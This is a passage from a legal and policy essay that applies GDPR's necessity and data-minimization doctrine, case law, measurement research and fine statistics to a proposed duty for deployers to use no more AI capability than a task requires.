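300 × 10 = 3,000 hours

which is almost two years of full-time work for one person. Some of the work would become outdated as staff found new uses and providers released new models. The office might also end up with several systems, each with its own supplier, passwords and security updates, so that the attempt to reduce risk would create new weak points. The figures are invented, and there seems to be no good evidence yet of what such a list would cost a real organization.

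The office could reduce the work by grouping related tasks, as the data protection authorities allow for related operations. At the same ten hours each, 15 groups would take 150 hours, or about four weeks. But the hardest task in a group would then determine how capable a model the office could use for every task in it. If "writing to residents" includes both appointment confirmations and replies to legal complaints, the office can use a model fit for legal complaints to confirm appointments. To prevent this, the office would need to put the complaints in a separate group, and an inspector would need to notice if it did not.

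An adjustable language model like the one Rauba and colleagues tested might eventually make separate purchases unnecessary. A single product could apply a different minimum to each task if the provider offered the settings.

For now, it would make more sense for the required detail in a system's stated purpose to depend on the system's access. Surplus ability is most dangerous in a system that can send messages, change records or reach the network, so the deployer of such a system should have to list its tasks one by one. An assistant that can only show text to the employee who asked for it could have a broader purpose, such as "drafting and summarizing internal documents". Many office chatbots would then not face a strict limit on general ability, which supporters of capability minimization may find hard to accept. But if a deployer had to write 300 separate justifications for a chatbot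 without access to anything, it would probably use the same text for each one.

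## Necessity: when a lesser means is enough

Even a narrow purpose doesn't settle how much data or capability an organization may use to achieve it. If the city office's purpose is to draft replies for a clerk to check, a court would still have to decide whether the mid-sized model is enough when the frontier agent drafts better. European courts make similar comparisons under the necessity test, which asks whether an organization could have achieved its aim as well by less intrusive means. They have applied the test strictly in some cases and loosely in others, and much depends on what "as well" means.

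### *Mousse*: buying a train ticket without a title

SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required every customer to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, a French association, complained to the CNIL that the company did not need this information and should at least offer another option, such as "neutral". The CNIL closed the complaint in March 2021. It considered the title necessary for the transport contract and found no breach of data minimization, because French businesses and public bodies commonly address people by title. Mousse then sued the CNIL in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU for guidance.

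The CJEU took the opposite view on January 9, 2025, in *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025). It accepted that a railway has to communicate with its customers, for example to send tickets and announce changes, and may want to do so politely. But it did not consider a customer's title "objectively indispensable" for this, because the company could use generic greetings. The Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), describes such greetings as a "workable and less intrusive solution".

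The company's own conduct supported this conclusion. Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the Court, noted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024) that SNCF Connect apparently already used phrases such as "Bonjour" and "Merci, bon voyage". The company also conceded that customers who ticked the wrong title would receive the same service. An authority could look for similar evidence about AI. If the city's frontier agent were out of service for a month and the mid-sized model handled the mail without trouble, the office would have difficulty arguing that the agent was necessary.

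The Court held that national customs do not count in deciding what is necessary, rejecting an argument made by SNCF Connect and the French government. By the same reasoning, the city office could not defend its frontier agent by pointing out that other cities use one. The French government had also tried to make custom part of the purpose, which it described as communicating in line with accepted practice. Szpunar rejected this as circular because it confuses the purpose with the means of achieving it. An office that gave its purpose as "answering mail with a frontier agent" would make the same mistake.

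The company's better reason was that staff may need to know the gender of some passengers, because some night trains have carriages reserved for women and some passengers with disabilities need personal assistance. The Court replied that the company could ask only those passengers. Likewise, if 2,000 of the city's 100,000 emails were too difficult for the mid-sized model, the office could justify using the agent for those 2,000 but not for the rest. But passengers tell the railway when they want a night train, whereas the office would first need a reliable way to recognize difficult emails.

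On July 31, 2025, the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's decision. It held in *Association Mousse* (2025) that the company could have achieved the same result by making the field optional. The result isn't quite the same, since a customer who leaves the field blank won't get the customary greeting, so the court in effect accepted a small loss. The court also found no evidence that leaving titles off tickets made it harder to check passengers' identities. It left any order or fine to the CNIL, which had to examine the complaint again. SNCF Connect said that it had already stopped asking for titles for some services and would stop completely in November 2025, more than four years after the CNIL closed the complaint.

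### *Huber*: a central register that works better

An older judgment of the same court, the European Court of Justice's *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), is the main authority for a looser reading. Huber, an Austrian insurance agent, moved to Germany in 1996. The German authorities kept his details, including his marital status, passports, and entries into and exits from the country, in a central register of foreign nationals. They had no such register for Germans, and in 2000 he asked them to delete his record.

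Germany also had about 7,700 district registers covering all residents. The Court was willing to assume that these contained everything officials needed to apply the law on residence, but still held that a central register could be necessary if it "contributes to the more effective application of that legislation". A less intrusive system could therefore be rejected because it worked less well, even if it was usable.

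The judgment was stricter on other points. The central register could contain only the data that officials needed to apply the residence law, and only authorities responsible for residence could have access for that purpose. Germany also used the register for statistics, but the Court ruled that this did not justify keeping named records, because anonymous data would do. The rulings on the central register and on statistics both depended on whether the lesser means worked equally well. Anonymous records are as good as named ones for counting people, while 7,700 separate registers may be slower to search than one.

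### "Just as effectively"

The Court has since turned this comparison into a formula. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), quotes it from the dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. When an organization relies on its legitimate interests, a court must check that the organization "cannot reasonably" achieve them "just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's rights. The Court repeated the formula in *Mousse* for every legal basis except consent, so the formula also covers the work of public authorities.

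This formula fits *Huber*, because a register that works better has no equally effective alternative. It also fits *Mousse*, which looks much stricter mainly because the passenger's title added nothing to the service. A ticket is either delivered or not, and addressing the passenger as "Madame" doesn't affect that. Officials applying residence law, however, can always do it a little faster or more accurately. When an organization aims to do something as well as possible, almost any improvement can make a more intrusive means necessary.

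Training an AI model is an aim of this kind. In May 2025 Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organization, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta argued that it had no equally suitable and less intrusive way to train them. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that the court rejected the application on May 23. According to Loschelder (2025), another law firm, the court found no less intrusive means that would work as well, because training undoubtedly requires large amounts of data.

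The ruling was preliminary, and *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) criticizes shortcomings in this and a related German judgment. Still, the ruling shows how the formula can work when more data produces a better result. A model trained on fewer posts might have been good enough for many uses, but Meta could reply that it would have been worse.

In data protection law, an organization that relies on its legitimate interests can pass the necessity test and still lose, because the court must then weigh those interests against the rights of the people affected. In *Mousse*, the CJEU said that the railway's interest in marketing could not prevail if using customers' titles created a risk of discrimination. A legislature that copied only the necessity test into an AI statute would leave out this safeguard.

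### Why an AI duty needs "adequate"

Suppose the statute allowed a deployer to use a strong system s* unless a less capable system s would achieve the purpose just as effectively. In the notation used earlier, the deployer would have to switch to s only if

Q(s, T) ≥ Q(s*, T)

The city office could then keep its frontier agent. The agent produces usable drafts 94% of the time and the mid-sized model 85%, so the mid-sized model is not equally effective. Even for sorting, where the classifier gets 96% of emails right and the agent 98%, the office could argue that the classifier would misdirect 2,000 more emails a year. Stronger models usually do better on demanding tasks, which is much of what "more capable" means, so a duty in this form would nearly always allow the stronger model.

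Under an adequacy rule, the weaker system only has to reach the threshold q₀. A court might take a middle way by relying on the word "reasonably" to disregard small differences. The table compares the three approaches for drafting, using an invented tolerance of ten percentage points and the office's earlier threshold of 80%. In the last column, a new version of the agent reaches 97% while the mid-sized model stays at 85%.

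| What the weaker system must achieve | Required system, agent at 94% | Required system, agent at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| The same score as the agent | Frontier agent | Frontier agent |
| A score within ten points of the agent's | Mid-sized model | Frontier agent |
| At least 80% | Mid-sized model | Mid-sized model |

With the tolerance, the mid-sized model passes at first, because the threshold is 84%. After the agent improves, the threshold rises to 87% and the model fails, although its drafts are no worse than before. The adequacy rule avoids this because its threshold doesn't depend on the agent's score.

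The choice of standard also changes what the office has to test. To decide whether a weaker system is as effective as the strongest one, the office must know how well the strongest one performs. If the weaker system only has to be adequate, the office can start with the classifier, move up to the mid-sized model if the classifier fails, and stop there if that model is adequate, without testing the frontier agent.

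The equal-effectiveness formula would still work for some AI duties. On very easy tasks, such as reading clearly printed postcodes, a small program and a frontier model may both get everything right, and the formula would then require the small program. The formula also suits limits on access. An agent would sort mail equally well without permission to open residents' tax files, just as SNCF Connect gained nothing from knowing a passenger's title. A legislature could therefore use this formula for access and an adequacy rule for general ability.

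### What "adequate" gives up

A drawback of the adequacy rule is that it ignores performance above the threshold, including the 9,000 rewrites a year that the agent would save the city's clerks. A statute could instead copy the balancing step from data protection law, but then the office and the authority would have to estimate the harm the agent might do.

The adequacy rule is hard to defend for some tasks. Suppose a weaker system finds 92% of the tumors on a set of medical scans and a stronger one finds 95%. If the law set the threshold at 90%, the hospital would have to use the weaker system and miss 30 more of every 1,000 tumors. A legislature would have to set the threshold so high that only the best systems passed, or exempt such tasks, as HIPAA does for disclosures made for treatment. The rule makes most sense where people can easily correct mistakes and further improvements matter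 little.

It also requires someone to decide what is good enough. The judges in *Mousse* could tell without a test that "Bonjour" is an acceptable greeting, but they would have no such intuition about whether 80% or 90% of a city's draft replies should be usable. An AI duty would therefore depend on measurements that the railway case did not need.

### Where data protection already affects the choice of model

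An organization's choice of AI method can already matter under data protection law. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, wrote data protection guidelines for people who develop information technology. Its *Data minimization* advises AI developers to choose the tools whose development uses the least personal data. With deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, developers may be unable to separate the data features the network needs from those it doesn't. *Data minimization* therefore advises them to avoid deep learning if another solution might produce the same outcomes.

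This comes close to capability minimization, since it tells developers to prefer one kind of model over another. But "the same outcomes" has the same weakness as "just as effectively", because a developer whose neural network is one percentage point more accurate than a simpler program could say that the outcomes differ. PANELFIT also quotes a more useful observation from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, that "not all AI systems need to provide a precise output". A developer who accepts this can settle for a simpler method that is accurate enough.

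Like the CJEU, PANELFIT requires organizations to show that the data they use are necessary for their objective, not just for the method they have chosen. Taylor Wessing (2025) draws a similar lesson from *Mousse* and advises companies to look for alternatives while designing a product, including quite different processes that need less data. Germany's section 3a had already required something similar.

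PANELFIT gives the example of Norway's tax administration, which built an AI tool to find errors in tax returns. It tested 500 variables during training and kept only 30 in the final model. According to PANELFIT, the developers could probably have avoided collecting so much data by choosing the variables more carefully at the start. However, they may have learned which 30 mattered from those tests. PANELFIT recommends starting with a restricted amount of data, adding more gradually and watching how the model's accuracy changes, much as the office could start with its classifier.

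The guidelines are non-binding advice, and they protect personal data. If the office replaced the frontier agent with the mid-sized model but left its access unchanged, the new model would read the same emails and files. The frontier model's developer may have used more personal data in training, but PANELFIT addresses its advice on this to developers, not to customers who rent a finished model. An office could therefore follow the advice and still use far more capability than its mail requires.

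## Measurement: finding the minimum

An adequacy rule requires measuring how well each system does the task and how capable it is. Data minimization similarly requires measuring the quality of a service and the amount of personal data it uses. Since about 2020, computer scientists have tried to quantify "no more than necessary" using these two measures, mostly for programs that predict something about a person. Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, conclude that such systems could technically use much less data than they do. The experiments support this, but the size of the possible reduction depends heavily on choices that the law doesn't specify.

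### Metrics and thresholds

Film recommendations are a useful test case because a service can make them without personal data but makes better ones with it. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) used film ratings from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. The researchers gave a recommendation program all the ratings from 70% of these people. For everyone else, they set aside some ratings as a test and gave the program only a few of the rest.

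The study used two metrics. RMSE is the typical error in the predicted ratings, which run from 0.5 to 5 stars. NDCG measures whether the films a person likes best come at the top of the list, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the averages for SVD, a program that describes each person and film by 30 numbers, when it was given a random selection of ratings.

| Ratings seen per person | Data withheld | Prediction error (RMSE) | Ranking score (NDCG) |
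|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.876 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.843 | 0.794 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.828 | 0.793 |
| Up to 100 | 6% | 0.818 | 0.795 |
| All | 0% | 0.818 | 0.793 |

Using one rating per person gives as good a ranking score as using all of them, but the prediction error is measurably higher even with 15. A company that wants to show people a good list could therefore need far less data than one that wants to predict their ratings, although both would call their purpose "recommending films". The program also still had complete ratings from the other 70% of people, so the whole service needs more data than these figures suggest.

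The best way to choose the ratings depended on the program. SVD's error rose from 0.843 to 0.974 when it used each person's seven favorite films instead of seven random ones. A second program, which finds people with similar tastes, did slightly better with the favorites.

Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, varied the threshold. For each person, they searched for the smallest part I of the viewing or listening history H that preserves a fraction η of the program's ranking score R:

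minimize the size of I, subject to: R(I) / R(H) ≥ η

The table shows the smallest share of the data that any of their main search methods needed, for two recommendation programs.

| Program | Dataset | To keep 98% of the score | To keep 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | MovieLens | 60.8% | 98.7% |
| EASE | Netflix | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| ItemKNN | MovieLens | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| ItemKNN | Netflix | 27.0% | 92.5% |

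For ItemKNN on MovieLens, the last two percentage points of performance require more than five times as much data as the first 98. Leysen and colleagues conclude that "arguably arbitrary" technical choices define what is necessary, which makes a universal standard difficult to set.

Their threshold also compares each program only with itself. On the Netflix data, EASE scored 0.375 after minimization, while ItemKNN scored only 0.324 even with full histories. A company could switch to the worse program, keep 98% of its lower score and report that it needs much less data. Whether that counts as better compliance depends on how good the recommendations have to be, which a relative threshold doesn't specify.

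Another approach is to stop collecting data when more of it hardly helps. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, collect ratings in batches and estimate after each batch how the error E falls with the number of ratings n. Collection stops once

−dE/dn ≤ t

where t is the smallest improvement per additional rating that still justifies asking for it. They fit the curve in three pieces, for the early phase with too little data, the phase of steady improvement and the phase in which the curve flattens.

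In a test with ratings of local businesses, the correct stopping point for one value of t was 42% of the available data. Collection stopped at 41% with the three-piece curve, 62% with a simpler and more common curve, and 25% with another. Lowering t to a fifth of its value moved the correct stopping point from 22% to 75% when the program first requested the ratings it could predict with the least certainty.

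An AI version of this rule might tell the city office to stop moving to stronger models once the next one adds less than two percentage points of accuracy. But the rule depends on how much accuracy rises with each step, so the size of the steps has to be measurable. Ratings can be counted, whereas two neighboring models on a price list could be almost equal in capability or very far apart.

Shanmugam and colleagues also warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of data. A deployer could similarly design a process that only a frontier agent can run.

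### Averages and individuals

Biega and colleagues distinguish two definitions of the minimum. The first sets a limit on the average loss of quality across all users, and the second applies that limit to each user. Withholding 90% of the ratings from SVD raised the average error by only 0.025, but some people's predictions became much worse, so the second definition allows much less minimization.

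It was also difficult to predict who would lose. Biega and colleagues tried six characteristics, including how many films a person had rated and how popular those films were. These explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses for the program that looks for similar people. The researchers consider it plausible that minimization hurts marginalized groups. A few ratings can be enough for a program to guess the tastes of someone who resembles thousands of other users, but people with few counterparts may have to reveal more to get the same service.

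Other experiments also found large differences between users. With EASE and a threshold of 99%, Netflix users with the shortest histories needed 78% of their data, while those with long histories needed 46%. Shanmugam and colleagues found that predictions for about 20% of users got worse as the program collected more data. Collecting a fixed amount of data from everyone would take too much from some people and leave others with a poor service.

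The same problem could go unnoticed in the city office's test results. Suppose that 20 of 400 test emails are in Portuguese and a model handles 388 of the 400 correctly, a score of 97%. If all 12 mistakes are in the Portuguese emails, it gets only 8 of those 20 right. The model would meet an adequacy threshold for the average score but would fail if the threshold applied to each language separately. The office might then need a more capable model for a small part of its mail.

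### Coarser data

An organization can also keep a field but make it less precise, for example by asking for an age group instead of a date of birth. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this for a model already in use. The method trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the model's predictions. If the tree's only questions about age are whether someone is over 30 and whether they are over 60, the model probably needs only three age groups, not exact ages.

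The method then feeds the coarser data to the original model and counts how many of its predictions stay the same. If more than enough do, it merges groups further. If too few do, it restores the full detail of one field at a time. This doesn't require retraining, but it treats the model's existing predictions, including its mistakes, as the standard.

To measure how much detail disappears from a numerical field, they divide the width of the new range by the width of the whole scale:

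detail lost = (highest value in range − lowest value in range) / (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

For ages between 0 and 120, a ten-year range scores 10/120, or about 8%, and a 60-year range scores 50%.

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023), in *From Principle to Practice*, show why such a score can mislead. Suppose a medical form has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and patients who answer A or B need medication. A clinic could merge A with B and C with D, or A with D and B with C. Both versions get the same score because they turn four answers into two, but only the first reveals exactly who needs medication. Staab and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how well an attacker could recover the original answers.

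Ganesh and colleagues also found that removing data did not reduce privacy risk to the same degree. They reduced a set of handwritten digits to about a fifth of its size and then tried to match the originals to the reduced versions. With most of their methods, they could still match nearly all of them. The AI equivalent would be a model that scores lower on a general test but keeps the one ability that could do serious damage.

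### Learning the minimum from the full data

Most of these methods need the fuller data to show that less would have been enough. Biega and colleagues point out that a service that never collects the extra ratings can't directly measure how much quality it loses without them. Staab and colleagues limit this problem to a small first group of people, who provide full details. The organization uses their data to choose age groups and other coarse categories, and everyone after them answers only with those categories.

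*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic review of the field, sorts the available techniques partly by when minimization happens. In federated learning, for example, people's own devices do part of the training, so the raw training data never leave those devices. Generating artificial records for later use, by contrast, requires real records first. The review finds that the techniques have different aims and are difficult to compare, and it lists standardized evaluation among the open problems. After several years of research, organizations still have no accepted test of whether they comply.

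An AI duty with an absolute threshold largely avoids this problem when the office chooses a model, but not when it sets permissions. To learn from an agent's log which permissions the agent needs, the office must first grant more permissions than the agent will keep. Testing the agent on copies of old emails, without a connection to live systems, would reduce the risk.

An outside auditor often can't see the training data or the model's internals. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella proposed a test for such cases in *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (2021). The auditor gives one input the same value for everyone and counts how many of the model's results change. If a lender's model makes almost the same decisions when every applicant's age is set to 40, the lender probably doesn't need to ask for ages.

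Testing inputs one at a time can miss duplicates. Suppose a model rejects anyone with an unpaid debt in either of two databases, and the databases always agree. Setting either one to "no debt" changes nothing, because the other still triggers the rejection. Each input looks unnecessary, but the model needs one of them. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) proposes editing trained models so that they use fewer inputs, and notes that models may rely on less important inputs as shortcuts. It still describes enforcing and verifying data minimization in an audit as unsolved.

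There may also be no single minimum. Ganesh and colleagues worked with records from a bank's telephone marketing campaign. A model trained on 18.75% of the entries was only 2% less accurate than one trained on all of them. They also ran the same algorithm five times with different random starting points, keeping a quarter of the data each time. The selections from any two runs overlapped by at most 25.51%. If this is a share of the entries kept, two random selections would overlap by about as much.

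An authority therefore could not tell the bank which entries were necessary, but it could show that the bank had kept too many by producing one much smaller set that works. The same approach would suit capability minimization. An authority could show that the city office had broken the rule by finding just one clearly less capable system that passes the office's test.

### No common scale for AI capability

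"Clearly less capable" is the difficult part to measure, because the capability C(s) of an AI system has no agreed unit. Everyone can at least agree on a count of ratings or fields, though it may be a poor measure of privacy. Rauba and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal computation a request reached, but treated this only as a proxy.

Regulators often measure models by their size or by the amount of computation used to train them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, accept that these are easy to measure but consider them poor indicators of harm. A limit on computation could cover a harmless climate model but not a small program that spreads false information. Such limits also become outdated quickly, because newer systems reach the same performance with much less computation.

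Another possible yardstick is perplexity, a long-established measure of how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave word i before seeing it. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is a single number, and nobody has to grade answers to calculate it.

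But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can make it better at planning or using tools without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a legal limit based on perplexity while its models became more capable.

A developer could also game the measure simply by making the model's probabilities more even, so that the most likely word gets 40% instead of 80%. This would generally worsen a good model's perplexity. But the same word would still be the most likely, so a model that always picks the most likely word would produce exactly the same text as before.

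Perplexity would also be a poor measure for the city office's choice. The office's classifier assigns departments and does not predict text, so it has no perplexity. A language model has the same perplexity whether or not it can send email. Perplexity could help rank two language models, but not the three systems the office is considering.

Wang and colleagues compare the risk of evasion to what happened under European law on genetically modified crops. The law targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and may be no safer. Wang and colleagues would use technical measures in AI regulation only if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits exceed the harms. An ordinary mail system would probably not meet these conditions, which counts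 against making every deployer rank systems by a general capability score.

### Testing a general-purpose model for one task

Adequacy is easier to measure than capability if the task is narrow. Wang and colleagues explain that a program built for one task has a clear target and a known range of inputs, and that different evaluators can repeat the same test. Developers usually hold back some examples with known answers and check how many the program gets right.

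A general-purpose model has no such target, because its basic training only teaches it to predict missing or next words. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Good results on these tests may be weak evidence of how well the model does a particular job.

Capability minimization gives measurement a target again, because the deployer has to name a task. The office can test a general-purpose model on its own old emails and ignore how well it answers questions about law or physics. However, the result applies to the whole setup, including the instructions and tools. Wang and colleagues note that the same model can behave very differently when these change.

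For example, the mid-sized model might sort 93% of emails correctly when the office only tells it to choose a department. If the office adds a description of each department and 20 sorted examples, the score might rise to 97%. If the threshold is 95%, the model is adequate only with the longer instructions. An office that wants the frontier agent could write careful instructions for it and a single line for the mid-sized model. A fair test would require the office to put similar effort into each system and to record the model version, instructions and tools.

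Tools can matter even more. A model that is unreliable at arithmetic may calculate a parking fine correctly with a calculator, and a model that can run programs can attempt many tasks that it can't do by writing text alone. To judge adequacy, the office needs to know how the model performs in its own setup, but to measure capability it would need to know the most that anyone could achieve with the model, including an attacker with better instructions and other tools. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still succeed with a different setup.

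### What 400 emails can show

Suppose the city office now wants a system to mark each email with both the right department and level of urgency. Clerks mark 400 randomly chosen old emails, and the office compares each system's answers with theirs. The results in this example are invented.

| System | Correct out of 400 | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 376 | 94% | 91.7% to 96.3% |
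| Mid-sized model | 388 | 97% | 95.3% to 98.7% |
| Frontier agent | 394 | 98.5% | 97.3% to 99.7% |

If the threshold is 95%, the duty requires the mid-sized model. If it is 97.5%, only the frontier agent passes.

The last column shows how far chance could have moved the scores, because another 400 emails would have produced slightly different results. For a score p from n emails, the usual 95% margin of error is

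1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

For the mid-sized model, this gives

1.96 × √( 0.97 × 0.03 / 400 ) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points in either direction. The two thresholds are only 2.5 points apart, so the test can barely distinguish a system that meets one from a system that meets the other.

The office's choice then depends on where the duty places the burden of proof. The duty could require the office to use a weaker system unless the test shows that it falls short, or let the office pass over a weaker system until the test shows that it is good enough.

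| Threshold | Going by the score alone | Weaker system unless it clearly fails | Weaker system only if it clearly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Mid-sized model | Classifier | Mid-sized model |
| 97.5% | Frontier agent | Mid-sized model | None of the three |

The choice of statistical method can also change which system the office must use. The simple formula is inaccurate for scores close to 100%. A common alternative, the Wilson interval, gives the mid-sized model a range of 94.8% to 98.3%. Because this range extends below 95%, the model would no longer clearly pass the lower threshold, and the office would have to use the frontier agent. A regulator would therefore need to specify the method along with the threshold.

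A larger test would help. To reduce the mid-sized model's margin to half a point, the office would need

1.96² × 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.005² ≈ 4,500 emails

At three minutes per email, clerks could mark 400 emails in 20 hours, but 4,500 would take 225 hours. Accuracy is even harder to measure for small groups. If the model got 18 of the 20 Portuguese emails right, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the office would have to collect many more of these emails to tell whether the model serves their senders adequately.

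Repeated attempts create another problem. A system that is right 94% of the time has a chance of about 23% of scoring 95% or more on 400 random emails. If an office tests it on five separate samples, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 73%

An office could keep testing a cheap classifier until it gets the result it wants, which may be a pass or a failure that justifies using a frontier agent, so the record would have to include every attempt.

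### Repeating the test

The results apply only to the versions and emails that the office tested. A provider may update a model, the office may change its instructions, or a new housing benefit may bring a new kind of email. A new small model may also be good enough.

Retesting how a system sorts is cheap once clerks have marked the emails, because a computer can compare the answers. Drafted replies cost more, because someone has to read each system's drafts. Suppose six new models or versions appear each year, the office checks 400 drafts from each at three minutes per draft, and clerks mark one fresh sample of 400 emails a year. The work would take

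6 × 20 + 20 = 140 hours

or about three and a half weeks. With samples of 4,500, it would take 1,575 hours, which is most of a full-time job. The larger test might well cost more than the harm it prevents in a mail system that can only save drafts, though it could be worthwhile for a system that decides on benefits.

Frequent testing under a strict threshold can also lead to needless replacements. A system whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would score below 95% in roughly half of its tests, so with six tests a year the office might have to replace it and bring it back several times without any real change in quality. To prevent this, the rule could let the office keep a system until its score falls below the threshold by more than the margin of error. With 400 emails and a threshold of 95%, the office could keep any system that scored at least about 93%.

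## Audits, fines and measured effects

Someone outside the city office has to be able to check the results of its tests, however careful they are. Data protection authorities have long experience of such checks, and since 2018 they have been able to impose large fines under the GDPR. Their cases show which failures to minimize data an outsider can prove and how long that takes. It is much harder to tell whether the rule has led organizations to hold less data.

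### What an auditor of data minimization examines

Much of the evidence is in documents that the GDPR requires controllers to produce. Article 30 requires most controllers to keep a record of their processing that lists the purposes, the categories of data and people, the recipients and, where possible, the planned deletion dates. Article 35 requires controllers to write an impact assessment before any high-risk processing, explaining why the processing is necessary and proportionate.

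Britain kept the minimization rule after it left the EU. Its regulator, the ICO, publishes an audit toolkit that covers data minimization in AI systems. The ICO expects an organization to review whether the personal data is relevant at each stage of development and training, before the system goes live. An auditor would look for these reviews in the development plan and check the impact assessment for the reasons for keeping any data. The auditor would also look for confirmation that the organization deleted the rest.

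Once the system is running, the organization should keep testing whether it could use less data, for example whether a postcode would produce the same result as a whole address. It should also trace duplicates and log who uses or changes the data. It needs a retention schedule that sets how long it keeps each kind of record, and evidence that it follows the schedule or has approved each exception.

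The retention schedule is the easiest part to audit. If a landlord's schedule requires deleting rejected applicants' bank statements after six months, but the archive contains statements from 2015, the auditor can identify the failure without judging how long a landlord should keep them. The postcode question is harder, because someone has to run the system both ways and decide whether the results are the same. Most of the other checks establish only that the organization considered the question and wrote down an answer, so an organization with complete files and weak reasons could do fairly well.

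### How many fines concern minimization

The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines, the Enforcement Tracker. By March 1, 2026, it contained 2,685 fines with a known amount and date, totaling about €6.11 billion, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026). CMS assigns each fine to one of nine categories. The most common is a missing legal basis. The second most common, "Non-compliance with general data processing principles," has by far the highest average fine.

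Four of the ten largest fines are in this second category. Together they come to

€405m + €390m + €345m + €290m = €1.43 billion

so breaches of the general principles account for at least 23% of the value of all fines. But these principles also include fairness, accuracy and security, which makes the category a poor measure of minimization. The €290 million fine, against Uber, was for sending drivers' data to the United States. The €405 million fine, against Meta, concerned children's Instagram accounts and did include a breach of minimization.

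The database also lists the articles that each decision cites, so someone could count the decisions that cite Article 5(1)(c). That count would be hard to interpret, because one fine often covers several breaches. For example, Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE* entry lists five articles for a single fine. The share of GDPR fines that depend on data minimization is therefore unknown.

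The totals depend on a few companies and countries. The ten largest fines make up about 69% of the money, and the other 2,675 average roughly €710,000. Ireland imposed nine of the ten largest. Spain imposed 1,048 fines, 39% of the total number, while the tracker lists only 117 for Germany and 74 for France. CMS suggests several possible reasons for these differences, including staff numbers, a preference for warnings in some countries, and different practices for publishing small fines. Spain's high count doesn't establish that Spanish companies hold the most surplus data.

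Courts also sometimes overturn large fines. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its behavioral advertising, which would still be the second-largest GDPR fine had it stood. In March 2026 a court set it aside because the regulator had not done its analysis properly (Reuters, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, 2026). The regulator, CNPD (2026), has to reassess the case, but says it has secured Amazon's compliance and that the court confirmed its key findings.

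### Deutsche Wohnen's archive

Deutsche Wohnen, a large Berlin landlord, kept tenants' documents in an archive with no function for deleting them. The documents included pay slips, bank statements, and tax and health insurance records, according to the Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026).

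The authority objected in 2017 that nobody could tell whether the company still needed the data. When the authority inspected again in March 2019, the company said it had taken the archive out of service and was about to move the data to a new system. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2023) explains that the authority considered the breach intentional because of the earlier warning. The authority fined the company about €14.5 million in October 2019.

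The litigation then turned to whether a German authority could fine a company directly or first had to prove that one of its managers had broken the law, a question unrelated to minimization. In December 2023 the CJEU allowed direct fines, but only where the company was at fault. The case went back to Berlin, and on June 9, 2026 the regional court confirmed that Deutsche Wohnen had breached data minimization and the related limit on storage, but reduced the fine to €900,000, about 6% of the original.

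According to Reuter (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen kommt mit blauem Auge davon*, the court found the breach intentional but gave the company credit for hiring auditors, consultants and IT specialists to adapt its systems. It also took into account that the breaches dated from when the GDPR was new, and that the authority itself had struggled to adjust to the law and to document the facts well enough for a trial.

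The company's lawyers put more weight on a conflict between the duty to delete data and the duty to keep records. Latham & Watkins' *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026) explains that tax authorities and auditors required the company to keep some of the same documents unaltered. By May 2018 it had spent more than €4 million on the new system, and it had locked the old data away to prevent misuse. The ICO's toolkit accepts a similar arrangement when a system can't delete data. The Berlin court still held that Deutsche Wohnen could reasonably have protected former tenants' data better and deleted them in time. MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026) noted that the judgment was not yet final and that both sides could appeal.

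### H&M's notes on its employees

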